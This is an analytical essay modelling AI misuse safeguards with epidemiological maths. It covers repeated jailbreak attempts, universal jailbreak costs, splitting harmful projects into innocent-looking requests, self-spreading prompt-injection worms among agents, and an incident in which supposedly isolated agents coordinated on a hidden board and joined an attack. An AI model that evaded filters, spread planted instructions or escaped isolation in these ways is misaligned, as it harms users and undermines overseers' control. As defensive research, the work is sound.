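Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem, because a vaccinated person may meet a virus many times. In 1984 Smith, Rodrigues and Fine compared two kinds of imperfect vaccine. A leaky vaccine partly protects everyone at each exposure, while an all-or-nothing vaccine protects some people completely and others not at all. Halloran, Haber and Longini (1992) used these as limiting cases in *Interpretation and estimation of vaccine efficacy under heterogeneity*. When researchers cannot tell which people a vaccine has protected, their estimate of its efficacy is highest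 if they assume it affects everyone equally and lowest if they assume it is all-or-nothing.

A developer that knows only how many attackers eventually got through faces the same ambiguity. Suppose half of a group succeeded within ten tries each. A leaky filter that produced this result would stop about 93% of individual tries, since the chance of stopping all ten would be 0.93^10, or about 0.5. An all-or-nothing filter that produced it would always stop half of the attackers and never stop the rest.

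Middleton, Eales and colleagues (2026), in *Incorporating vaccine effects into epidemiological models*, show how repeated exposure wears down leaky protection. If each exposure infects an unvaccinated person with probability *y*, the chance that someone with a leaky vaccine of strength *e* catches the disease within *n* exposures is

1 − [1 − *y*(1 − *e*)]ⁿ.

With *y* = 0.1 and *e* = 0.7, vaccinated people have a 70% lower risk than unvaccinated people after one exposure, about 60% lower after ten and 48% lower after twenty. With an all-or-nothing vaccine that works in 70% of people, the reduction stays at 70% regardless of the number of exposures.

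A chatbot without a filter usually answers the first time, so *y* is close to 1 for misuse, and the formula becomes 1 − *e*ⁿ, the same as for repeated tries. Protection then falls much faster than it does with a vaccine. After ten exposures, the 70% leaky vaccine still prevents most infections, while a 70% filter stops only 3% of people who try ten times. The vaccine has less to prevent, because even unvaccinated people can go through ten exposures without falling ill.

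A leaky vaccine gives the least protection to people who are exposed to the virus often. *Leaky Vaccines Protect Highly Exposed Recipients at a Lower Rate* (Edlefsen, 2014) gives the example of a vaccine that halves the risk per exposure. It protects about half of the people with one exposure but about 0.2% of those with nine. By the same arithmetic, if 90% of misusers try once and 10% try nine times, a filter that blocks half of all attempts raises the persistent group's share of those who succeed from 10% to 18%. Incident reports would then make misusers as a group look more determined than they are.

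Strong filters on a few systems resemble what *Heterogeneity in malaria exposure and vaccine response* calls a leaky-or-nothing vaccine, an intermediate type that partially protects some people and leaves others unprotected. If everyone makes five tries on the same system, 69% succeed under the strong policy in the example, compared with 99.8% under the weak one, because most people who face a 95% filter still fail after five tries, while almost nobody fails five times against a 30% filter.

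A chatbot's filter differs from a vaccine because vaccinated people keep their protection wherever they go, while the filter does nothing once someone opens a different chatbot. A ban that providers shared and tied to the real person would come closer to all-or-nothing protection, because the first detection would end that person's access everywhere. Removing dangerous material from the training data would have a similar effect on one system.

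Strong safeguards on a few systems can be worth more than their average strength suggests. In one of the simulations by Lee and colleagues, half the population received a 60% effective vaccine against a disease with an *R0* of 2.5. The disease eventually infected 63% of people if the vaccine was leaky and 50% if it was all-or-nothing, although the initial *R* was the same for both. The all-or-nothing vaccine did at least as well in every case they examined.

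An average strength can also hide large differences between requests. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) analysed repeated jailbreak attempts on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and a small Llama 3 model, using 159 harmful requests. For each request, the chance of at least one success rose with the number of tries roughly as 1 − *w*ⁿ predicts. The average across all requests usually rose much more slowly, because a few requests almost never got through. Llama 3 was the exception because every request eventually worked on it.

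A test with one try per request gives the same result for any filter that stops half of all first tries, but such filters can differ widely when people try again. If every request has a 50% chance of passing on each try, 97% of requests pass within five tries. If the chance varies evenly from 0 to 100% across requests, 83% pass within five tries. If half the requests always pass and the other half never do, the figure stays at 50%.

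### When many requests have to pass

Other plans need a series of answers. A fraud gang might want a fake company website, a set of customer reviews, a script for phone calls and replies to suspicious victims. If it needs *k* answers and one detection ends the whole attempt, its chance of success is

(1 − *w*)ᵏ.

With *w* = 0.2 and *k* = 10, this is 11%, so a filter that lets most people through on any one request stops about nine out of ten of these gangs.

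In the running example, this reverses the ranking from the last comparison:

| Plan | Weak filters everywhere | Strong filters on a few |
|---|---|---|
| One success in five tries on the same system | 99.8% | 69% |
| Ten requests that all have to pass | 3% | 60% |

The strong filters stop nearly every long plan attempted on the systems that have them, but the 60% of people on other systems face no filter. Under the weak policy, everyone faces ten chances of detection, so the weak filters stop more long plans even if nobody moves to an unfiltered system.

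However, weak safeguards on every system do better only if a detection ends the attempt. If the gang can retry refused requests, it needs only one success at each step. With *w* = 0.2 again, it gets all ten answers 66% of the time if it can repeat each refused request once, and 92% of the time if it can repeat each one twice. A gang that loses its account has similar options, since it can open another account or keep the answers it already has and take its remaining questions to a different chatbot.

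A gang can also make each request look more innocent. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) studied people who divide a harmful project into pieces that seem harmless, so that a filter checking each request separately has little to detect. In the fraud tests of *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, how people divided a request mattered about as much as which model they asked. If dividing the work doubles the number of requests to 20 but lowers the chance of detecting each one from 20% to 2%, the gang's chance of success rises from 11% to 67%.

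Brown and colleagues see promise in safeguards that examine a user's requests together instead of one at a time, though people can try to evade these by switching accounts. A weak filter on every system cannot connect a user's requests if it checks each one separately. It needs at least a record of each user's requests, preferably one that other providers can see.

### Failures that go together

Both formulas assume that each result is independent of earlier ones. In practice, a request that fails once often fails again, and a trick that works on one question often works on the next.

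If the results are perfectly correlated, every request gets the same result as the first, and the chance of success is 1 − *w* for any number of requests. Someone who needs one answer and has five tries against a filter that blocks 50% of requests then succeeds 50% of the time instead of 97%. For a gang that needs all ten of its requests to pass a filter that blocks 20%, the chance rises from 11% to 80%. Correlation therefore lowers an attacker's chance of success when one answer is enough and raises it when every request has to pass.

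A universal jailbreak is the extreme case of correlation, and an attacker can create it on purpose. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as an automatic or trivially easy way of rewording any question so that the model answers as if it had no safeguards. Someone who has one faces *w* = 0 from then on, so a plan with ten requests is as easy as a plan with one. An attacker needs to find a universal jailbreak only once, and can then publish it for everyone else.

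FAR.AI uses a looser definition, a jailbreak that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. The difference matters for long plans. If failures are independent and one detection ends the attempt, a plan with ten requests succeeds only about 6% of the time with a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests, and about 90% of the time with one that works on 99%.

The cost of finding a universal jailbreak may be a better measure of a filter than the share of ordinary requests it stops. In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks on four leading models. It estimated that $58 was enough to find a jailbreak that worked on Grok 4.5 in every field it tested. It found no such jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000. Skilled attackers would probably find more jailbreaks than these tests did.

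Safeguards on different systems can also fail together. This matters most for the weak policy, which relies on people meeting a fresh obstacle each time they move to another system. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, using 150 small models that had all received the same safety training. They looked at jailbreak prompts that got past a model at least nine times in ten. Such a prompt was equally reliable on a second model in 75% of cases if both models came from the same pretraining run, the long first stage of training on general text. The figure was 61% for models from separate runs on the same data, and 59% if the data also differed.

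So a jailbreak often carried over from one model to another, but far from always. When two models were trained on the same data in separate runs, the same type of attack worked best on both in only 27% of pairs. These models had about a billion parameters each, far fewer than leading systems have, and the study tested the models' own refusals, not separate classifiers.

If every small developer installs the same free classifier, their safeguards vary much less. Someone who repeats the same words on another chatbot gets the same refusal, so success in the running example stays at 70% however often people move. But once anyone finds wording that gets past the classifier, that wording works on every system that depends on the classifier. A foundation that funds such a classifier could reduce this risk by funding two or three different ones, or by paying for quick updates.

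### Which policy each condition favours

The figures below show the share of plans that succeed in the running example. The weak filters stop 30% of requests on every system, and the strong filters stop 95% of requests on systems that together receive 40% of attempts. Except where noted, people blocked under the strong policy can find an unfiltered system capable of the same task.

| Condition | Weak filters everywhere | Strong filters on a few | Policy favoured |
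|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked people give up | 70% | 62% | The one with the higher strength × coverage |
| 80% of blocked people try once more | 87% | 92% | Weak |
| 80% try again after every refusal | 92% | 92% | Neither |
| 80% never give up and 20% give up at once | 94% | 92% | Strong, slightly |
| 80% try once more, on a system chosen at random | 87% | 81% | Strong |
| 80% try once more, and the weak filters miss 5% of attempts | 94% | 92% | Strong, slightly |
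| 80% try once more, and only the strongly filtered systems can do the task | 87% | 9% | Strong |
| Everyone makes five tries on one system, and one success is enough | 99.8% | 69% | Strong |
| Ten requests have to pass, and one detection ends the plan | 3% | 60% | Weak |
| Everyone has a universal jailbreak for every filter | 100% | 100% | Neither, until developers fix it |

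## Harm that spreads from one AI agent to another

Some attacks can spread from one AI agent to another like a computer worm. An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with little supervision, such as reading email, editing files and running commands. Agents often fail to distinguish their owner's instructions from those planted by an attacker in a document or message. If the attacker includes an instruction to copy the planted text, the agent may save the text in the notes it rereads every session, then include it in messages or files that other agents read, and those agents can spread it in the same way.

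Harm that spreads between AI agents resembles a respiratory virus more than any other form of AI harm does. Each infected agent can infect others, and a message may have to pass two filters, one when it leaves an agent and one when it reaches the next.

### How quickly people have to repair infected agents

The spread depends on three quantities. Reach, *k*, is the number of agents an infected agent contacts in one cycle (one round of messages). The success rate, *p*, is the chance that a contact infects another agent. The clean-up rate, *g*, is the share of infected agents that people or software repair each cycle. A repaired agent can be infected again, unlike the recovered patients in the mask models.

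In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured *p* for OpenClaw, an open-source program for running personal agents. They ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with five models, three routes of infection and three harmful tasks. A trial counted as a success only if the agent saved the planted instruction, carried out the harmful task after a restart and passed the instruction on. The success rate was 63% overall and ranged by model from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5.

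The team then projected an outbreak among 40,000 agents, roughly the number of active OpenClaw installations, assuming that each infected agent contacts five others per cycle. If people repair 5% of infected agents per cycle, infections settle at 95% of agents when the agents run on Kimi and 97% when they run on Minimax. If people repair 50% per cycle, infections settle at 37% and 58%, respectively.

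In these equations, infections grow at a rate of ln(1 + *kp*) and disappear at a rate of −ln(1 − *g*). The infection therefore persists only if

*kp* > *g*/(1 − *g*).

A filter that stops a fraction *e* of successful contacts lowers *kp* to *kp*(1 − *e*). With *k* = 5 and *p* = 0.40, *kp* is 2. At 50% clean-up the threshold is 1, so the filter must stop at least half of successful contacts. At 5% clean-up the threshold is 0.053, so it must stop at least 97.4%.

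| Infected agents repaired per cycle | Filter strength needed, *p* = 0.40 | Filter strength needed, *p* = 0.84 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 97.4% | 98.7% |
| 20% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 50% | 50% | 76% |
| 70% | No filter needed | 44% |

The formula matches the one case in which the projected outbreak died out. In that case, each agent contacted one other, *p* was 0.63 and people repaired half of the infected agents per cycle, so *kp* was below the threshold of 1.

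Weak filters on every agent can therefore end an outbreak only if clean-up is fast. At 5% clean-up and *p* = 0.40, a 50% filter on all agents lowers the settled level of infection from 95% to 93%. Strong filters on a few agents don't end the outbreak either, because even a perfect filter would have to protect 97% of agents to end it.

Whether repair is fast depends on how often agents exchange messages. If each message cycle lasts an hour, a security team that repairs 71% of infected agents in a day repairs only 5% of those still infected per cycle.

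The 50% figure is also optimistic in two ways. First, in the equations, each round of repairs also reaches agents that caught the infection earlier in the same cycle. If repairs reach only agents that were already infected when the cycle began, the threshold becomes *kp* > *g*, and the filter has to stop 75% of contacts. At 5% clean-up, the filter has to stop 97.5%, which is almost the same as before.

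Second, an agent can spread an instruction without obeying the rest of it. Kimi passed the instruction on in 55% of trials, often while refusing to run the harmful command. With *p* = 0.55, the share that the filter must block at 50% clean-up rises from 50% to 64%.

Retries help infected agents, as they help scammers. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, which raised Kimi's success rate from 22% to 40%. If agents ignored a peer after its first failed attempt, *kp* would fall from 2 to 1.1, and at 50% clean-up a filter that stopped 9% of contacts would be enough to stop the spread. Some of that benefit would disappear if the infected agent tried again in the next cycle.

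### Cheap protection for every agent

The easiest safeguard to add is a written warning in each agent's standing instructions. Zhang and colleagues tested three warnings that OpenClaw users had published. General advice to be careful lowered the average attack success rate across four models from 65% to 55%. Telling agents to treat outside content as data lowered it to 53%, and explicitly banning them from changing their own configuration at a stranger's request lowered it to 37%.

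The last warning is equivalent to a filter with *e* = 0.43. With five contacts per cycle and 50% clean-up, it would lower the settled level of infection from 52% to 34%. With 5% clean-up, the level would fall only from 96% to 95%.

Warnings worked better in *Mind Viruses* (2026), which studied ideas and goals that agents spread by persuading one another. Those ideas did not spread to agents that had received an explicit warning about them. An agent that knows about such attempts may resist an argument more easily than an instruction already in its own configuration file, where it looks like something the owner wrote.

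OpenClaw can also run an agent's tools in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment whose changes disappear at the end of the session, so the agent cannot permanently save the planted instruction. This worked much better than any warning, and no infection succeeded with the sandbox on. Restricting which commands an agent could run blocked the harmful tasks but barely slowed the spread, with agents passing the instruction on in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the restriction.

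Few OpenClaw users seem to turn on its sandbox. Zhang and colleagues found 82 readable OpenClaw configuration files on the code-sharing site GitHub, and none enabled it. Public files may not represent private installations, but they suggest that the choice between weak and strong protection is partly artificial, because the strong safeguard already comes with the software. Changing the default could turn it on in most new installations.

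Where only filters are available, the comparison depends on which messages the filters check. The weak filters from the earlier example stop 30% of harmful messages on every agent, while the strong filters stop 95% on a random 40% of agents. With *kp* = 2 and 50% clean-up, the outbreak ends if the filters bring *kp* below 1.

| What the filters check | *kp* with weak filters on every agent | *kp* with strong filters on 40% of agents |
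|---|---|---|
| Incoming messages | 1.40 | 1.24 |
| Incoming and outgoing messages, independently | 0.98 | 1.20 |

When the filters check both directions, the mask formula applies again, and the weak filters barely end the outbreak while the strong ones do not. This holds only if the two checks are independent. If every agent uses the same classifier, the second check adds little, and *kp* under the weak policy stays close to 1.40.

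Instructions also spread more reliably when their wording stays fixed. In *AgentWorm*, when agents passed on instructions in their own words, the instructions became vaguer with each retelling and 74% of later steps succeeded. When agents passed on a pointer to a fixed copy instead, 86% to 96% of later steps succeeded.

### Limiting how many agents one message reaches

A filter has to recognise a malicious message, but a limit on reach does not. Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, modelled the start of an outbreak as a branching process, in which each infected agent sends one message to *k* readers and each reader becomes infected with probability *p*. The reproduction number is then

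*R* = *k* × *p*.

They concluded that spread depends only on the number of agents that read each message multiplied by the chance that it infects each reader, so halving the number of readers does as much as halving the success rate. Making agents ten times harder to infect achieves nothing if each message also reaches ten times as many of them.

The value of *p* comes from published tests of planted instructions. The most resistant model in one set of tests, Claude Opus 4.6, followed 10.7% of them. At that rate, a message needs at least ten readers for *R* to exceed 1. With ten readers, one infected agent has a 14% chance of starting an outbreak that never dies out, and with 20 readers the chance is 85%. Both probabilities are probably too high for that model, because an agent that follows an instruction doesn't always pass it on.

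The number of readers multiplied by *p* gives *R*, which determines whether a lasting outbreak is possible but not exactly how likely it is. Five readers with *p* = 0.40 and 20 readers with *p* = 0.10 both give *R* = 2, but in the model the chance of a lasting outbreak is 89% in the first case and 82% in the second. The model also has each agent spread the infection only once. An agent that stays infected and keeps sending messages needs far fewer readers per cycle to sustain an outbreak, which is why slow repair does so much harm in the *AgentWorm* projection.

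In a separate study, Wang and Saxena simulated a stock market in which harm spread even though no agent was infected. They measured how three language models reacted to a fake report that a company was under investigation, then had hundreds of simulated agents trade in the same way. The agents sold, and the price crashed in every run with 400 agents.

Requiring agents to confirm the news with a second source prevented the crash when every agent did so. When the check failed for a random half of 400 agents, the market still crashed in 88% of runs. It crashed in 80% to 100% of runs when the check failed for a quarter of 800 agents. Both cases left about 200 agents unprotected, and with one of the models, 200 agents were enough to crash the market in 92% of runs. The number of unprotected agents mattered more than the percentage protected. A rule outside the models that froze orders after a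 sharp fall worked much better, cutting the average drop with 400 agents from about 9.6% to 1.1%.

### When a few agents do most of the spreading

The calculations so far treat all agents as equally connected. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated offices and social circles in which some agents were more connected than others. Each person had an assistant with a private memory. The assistants could not message one another, so a planted instruction could spread only through the files that people exchanged in their ordinary work.

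The largest simulations started with three infected files and ran 30 assistants for up to 60 time steps. The researchers ran three of these simulations with each of four models. The infection reached 60–80% of assistants that used GPT-5.6 Luna and 90–100% of those that used DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B. Across all four models, assistants infected in the first 15 steps each infected an average of 1.66 others, with averages for individual models ranging from 1.3 to 2.1.

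The spread was uneven. Of the infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the top fifth caused 69% of transmissions. Three assistants directly infected 19, 16 and 12 others, and each had its files read by more assistants than any other in its run.

For a rough comparison of policies, suppose a filter checks the files that an assistant produces. What matters then is the share of transmissions that pass through filtered assistants. Starting from *R* = 1.66:

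| Policy | *R* |
|---|---|
| No filter | 1.66 |
| 30% filter on every assistant | 1.16 |
| 95% filter on a random fifth | 1.34 |
| 95% filter on the fifth that spread most | 0.57 |

Strong protection of the assistants that spread the most harm brings *R* well below 1, while the weak filter leaves the outbreak growing. The selective policy covers a fifth of the assistants, but they account for 69% of the transmissions.

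However, a planner has to choose those assistants before the outbreak, and the 69% figure was calculated in hindsight. Even if every infected agent were equally likely to infect others, and infected one on average, the top fifth would still cause about half of all transmissions by luck alone. The planner needs a visible sign of which assistants are likely to infect the most others, such as how many people read an assistant's files. In this example, the chosen fifth must account for more than 32% of transmissions to beat the weak filter, and for 42% to bring *R* below 1.

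With GPT-5.6 Luna, weak filters on every assistant can work better than strong filters on a few. No Luna assistant infected more than three others, and the most infectious fifth caused 49% of transmissions, about what chance would produce. A 30% filter on every assistant would lower Luna's *R* from 1.32 to 0.92, while a 95% filter on a fifth of them would lower it only to 1.07 if that fifth were no more infectious than the rest.

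Widely read files should be protected too. One file infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps, long after its author had finished with it. Repairing the author's memory would not have stopped this, and repaired assistants could have been reinfected by the same file. One chain of infections stalled for 23 steps and then reached five more assistants. A clean-up rate that counts only repaired agents therefore overstates how much has been repaired.

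Several features of the experiment probably exaggerate the danger. The attack relied on assistants contacting a server that the attacker controlled, and a list of approved addresses would block that contact. In tests without the server, which used a different model, the infection reached a second assistant in 30% of runs and a third in 12%. Most of the planted goals were also harmless, such as a preference for a brand of drink. With only dangerous goals, the share of runs that reached a fourth assistant in the chain fell from 24% to 8% for Luna and from 76% to 39% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

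### Outbreaks that nobody plants

An outbreak may start without an attacker. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) proposed that one agent might take a forbidden shortcut by accident and others might copy it. In their account, *R* is the number of agents that a misbehaving agent contacts before someone stops it, multiplied by the chance that each adopts its behaviour. Training that makes accidents rarer prevents some outbreaks but does not slow those that start.

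To measure adoption, researchers gave agents 20 tasks in three versions: a normal request, a direct request for something harmful, and work left unfinished by another agent that was about to do the same harmful thing. In the last version, the only new message told the agent to continue.

| Model | Harm on normal tasks | Harm after a direct request | Harm after taking over unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|
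| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |

GLM-5.3-Flash resisted 90% of unsafe goals when they were requested directly but 60% when the same goals arrived as a colleague's unfinished work, so a developer that tested only direct requests would overestimate its resistance. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Wu and colleagues used a modified model to write the unsafe work instead of waiting for a real accident, and they did not test whether agents passed the behaviour on.

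The same study tested whether agents meant to work separately could reach one another. In one widely available testing tool, two supposedly separate agent environments could exchange data under the default settings. Turning off the receiving environment's network stopped this. Closing such a channel lowers *k* for every agent at once and doesn't require recognising bad content.

### Evidence from outside the simulations

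Agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

This is the clearest known case of harmful behaviour by a large group of agents, but it doesn't provide a reproduction number. Wu and colleagues point out that the agents could have found the board through a hidden channel, through something in their shared task materials, or independently. Only the first would count as spread from agent to agent, although messages on the board may have recruited agents after they arrived. To tell these explanations apart, investigators would need to know what each agent had read before it joined.

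OpenAI also discovered self-copying instructions in June 2026, when it used an automated attacker to train GPT-5.6 against planted instructions, according to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report. In the company's examples, agents copied the instructions into their own emails and files. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw no effects outside simulated tools. OpenAI now includes such instructions when training future models, which would lower *p* for every agent that uses those models.

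People have tried to plant instructions where deployed agents will read them. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a count of 506 such posts within 72 hours on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. The count doesn't show how many agents followed the instructions or whether any passed them on.

The simulations cannot fill this gap because their most important inputs are assumed. Zhang and colleagues chose the five contacts per cycle and the two clean-up rates rather than measuring them in real use. They expect real outbreaks to be slower than those in their tests, since people may notice a suspicious request and agents must also attend to other messages. In the 30-assistant groups, the file exchanges were arranged so that outbreaks would neither die out at once nor trivially reach everyone, so an *R* above 1 there partly reflects the design. Every assistant in a run also used the same model, whereas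 a real office might use several.

An operator of many agents could measure these quantities directly by planting a harmless marked instruction in a test network. The operator could calculate *k* and *p* from logs of which agents read the instruction, saved it and passed it on. The time staff took to remove every copy, including those in shared files, would show whether repair is fast enough for a weak filter to work.

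## Measuring what a filter stops and what it costs

The calculations so far have assumed each filter's strength. To evaluate a real filter, testers need to measure its catch rate (the share of plain harmful requests it blocks), the effort it takes to get past it, and its false alarm rate (the share of harmless requests it blocks by mistake).

Each figure is misleading without the others. Most classifiers give an exchange a score and block it if the score passes a threshold. A developer can raise the catch rate to any level by lowering the threshold, but this also raises false alarms. A filter that blocked every request would stop every scammer, but it would also make the system useless to everyone else. The catch rate also covers only people who ask plainly, and determined misusers soon try other approaches.

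### Plain requests and deliberate attacks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) measured catch rate and effort for four leading models in July 2026. The team, from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, assembled 360 harmful requests in five fields: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical questions that outside experts had reviewed, and the other half made their harmful purpose obvious.

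The researchers first put each request to each model ten times in plain words. They counted a request as answered if any of the ten replies gave real help. They then tested 1,500 jailbreaks, each a combination of known techniques. A program picked 1,000 of the combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose the other 500. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least three-quarters of the 72 requests in at least one field.

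| Model | Plain requests answered, of 360 | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert choices | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 15 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

Finding a universal jailbreak cost at least 50 times as much for GPT-5.6 Sol as for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but a test of the catch rate alone would rank them as equals, because each answered one plain request out of 360. All four models have strong safeguards against someone who gives up easily. Even Grok 4.5, the weakest of the four, refused 96% of the plain requests through all ten tries.

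*A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, November 2026) found an even wider gap. The model answered 0.3% of plain harmful requests but up to 99.4% under deliberate attack.

Skill greatly increased the success rate. On Grok, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini, the figures were 46% and 2%. The fields with high success rates were nearly the same for both, so the expert mostly exploited weak points that the random search had also found. A low-effort automated search can therefore show a developer where its safeguards are weak, even though it underestimates how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

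### What the dollar figures mean

Timm and colleagues calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing what they spent on queries by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. An attacker needs only one jailbreak, but has to test it enough to know that it is reliable. The team estimated that this would cost $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the field. An attacker who skipped the cheap first round of testing would pay several times more. The ranking of the models stayed the same under every set of assumptions the team tried.

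The $14,000 figure is instead a lower limit, calculated from a search that tested 1,000 random combinations and found no jailbreak. If a share *p* of all combinations worked, the chance that all 1,000 would fail is (1 − *p*)^1000, which is 5% when *p* is 0.3%. So up to about three combinations in 1,000 might work without the search finding any. The team calculated the cost of finding a jailbreak that rare. A longer search that also found nothing would have produced a higher figure. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 may differ greatly in strength and still share the same lower limit.

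Biology was an exception for the two weaker models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini. The random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either, and the expert found none on Grok. The detailed Grok results contradict FAR.AI's statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that a $58 attack on the model worked in every field.

A likely reason is that both companies have put an extra filter on biology. Grok's provider rejected more than 80% of plain biology requests before the model produced any text, and Gemini's rejected at least 97%. Neither provider rejected any plain cyberattack requests at that stage. There are also other ways to resist these attacks. OpenAI's provider-level filter rejected only about 1% of plain chemical requests, yet the team found no universal jailbreak for chemistry on GPT-5.6 Sol.

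These results also show why a planner needs a separate measurement for each kind of misuse. Grok 4.5 appears well protected against questions about pathogens and poorly protected against questions about malware, and an average of the two would hide that difference. An update can also improve protection in one field while weakening it in another. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biology on the older Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model had at least as many as the older one in the other four fields.

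Several choices made the test easier to withstand than a real attack. It left out attacks that adapt to the model's replies, which tend to work best against well-protected systems but cost more to run. The program that graded the answers missed 24% of the successes that human graders recognised and wrongly counted a failure as a success only 2% of the time, so the true number of jailbreaks is probably higher.

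Other choices may make the attacks look cheaper or more harmful than they are. The estimates assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, and they include the price of queries but not of replacing banned accounts. The graders checked whether answers were specific and relevant but not whether they were correct, and jailbreaks can make a model's answers worse. When Cunningham and colleagues applied two attacks to Claude Opus 4, its score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to 32% with one and 49% with the other. Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this drop disappears as models become more capable, so developers can't rely on it.

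The leaderboard also does not measure false alarms. Claude Fable 5's provider rejected all 360 plain requests before the model answered, but a filter could achieve this by rejecting most questions about chemistry or hacking.

### Later results and other measures of effort

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,500 tries doesn't mean none exists. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that testers have since found one that gets GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks.

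Testers at the UK AI Security Institute measure how long it takes to get past a system's safeguards. Davies reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that they needed five hours to get help with biological misuse and ten minutes to get other harmful content. Within six months, the time for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours, an improvement Davies attributes to engineering work. The testers eventually broke every system, and open-weight models took about a fifteenth of the effort. A model's general ability explained only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so developers can't expect safeguards to improve just because their models become more capable.

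Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the chance that a single attack succeeds. In tests of chemical misuse in November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. For biological misuse, the figures were 2.9% and 6.2%. If attempts are independent, someone using attacks of this quality on chemical questions would have about an even chance of at least one success after 50 attempts on Astra or 12 on Neon.

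The company also runs public competitions in which people try to break models. In one set of results, 4,508 testers made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. If every attempt had the same 2.8% chance, a tester who made 165 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once. Testers averaged more than 1,200 attempts each, yet only 1,179 of them, about a quarter, ever succeeded. A small group probably made most of the attempts, or some testers were much better than others. Either way, the average success rate is a poor measure of what a particular attacker can do.

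The catch rate on plain requests measures the filter's strength, *e*, against casual misusers. For determined misusers, the money or time needed to get past the filter is a more useful measure, because a planner can compare it with what they would be willing to spend. A fraud gang that expects to earn $100,000 won't be deterred by a cost of $278.

### Scoring refusals against helpfulness

Some tests combine refusals and false alarms in one score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced one of them, the Artificial Analysis Safety Index, on 1 December. The index draws on four public tests and one of the company's own, which checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. Each model receives harmful requests and harmless ones on the same subjects. The score is a weighted average of the share of harmful requests it refuses and the share of harmless ones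 it answers, with more weight on refusals. If the score counted only refusals, a model that refused everything would come first.

A combined score can hide the tradeoff a planner cares about. Suppose that refusing harmful requests counts for 70% of the score and answering harmless ones counts for 30%. A cautious model that refuses 95% of harmful requests and answers 80% of harmless ones scores 90.5. A more permissive model that refuses 88% and answers 96% scores 90.4. The scores are nearly equal, but the permissive model answers more than twice as many harmful requests, and the cautious one refuses five times as many harmless ones.

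The index tests closed models through their developers' own services, so their scores include the effect of any filters there. It tests open-weight models on a local computer without safety classifiers. This is a fair test of what a determined misuser can do, since a determined misuser can download the model and run it the same way. It underestimates the protection that casual misusers meet, because many of them use open-weight models through a hosting company that may have added a filter. If a foundation paid hosting companies to install classifiers, no open-weight model's score would rise, even if the classifiers stopped a great deal of misuse.

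Testers usually look for false alarms with harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest* page describes a well-known set of 450 questions that includes both harmless questions of this kind and unsafe counterparts. The lab lists the test as saturated, which means it no longer separates the best models. Such tests also measure only how often a model errs on hard cases, so a developer has to run its filter on real traffic to learn how often ordinary users meet a false alarm.

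### How a cascade reduces the cost

Running a strong classifier on every exchange is expensive. Anthropic's 2025 system, which used separate classifiers for requests and answers, added 23% to the cost of running the model. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more than that pair. A cascade saves money by running the expensive classifier only on suspicious exchanges.

Suppose the first classifier uses a third as much compute as the second and passes on a tenth of the traffic. The average compute per exchange is then 1/3 + 1/10, or 43% of what it would take to run the second classifier on everything. The first cascade that Cunningham and colleagues built had roughly these proportions. Its first classifier accounted for about 77% of the cascade's compute because it ran on all the traffic.

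They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe. As a language model processes and generates text, it computes many internal numbers, called activations, that represent the text. A probe is a very small classifier that takes these activations as input. Since the model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. In the final system, a probe scores every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier.

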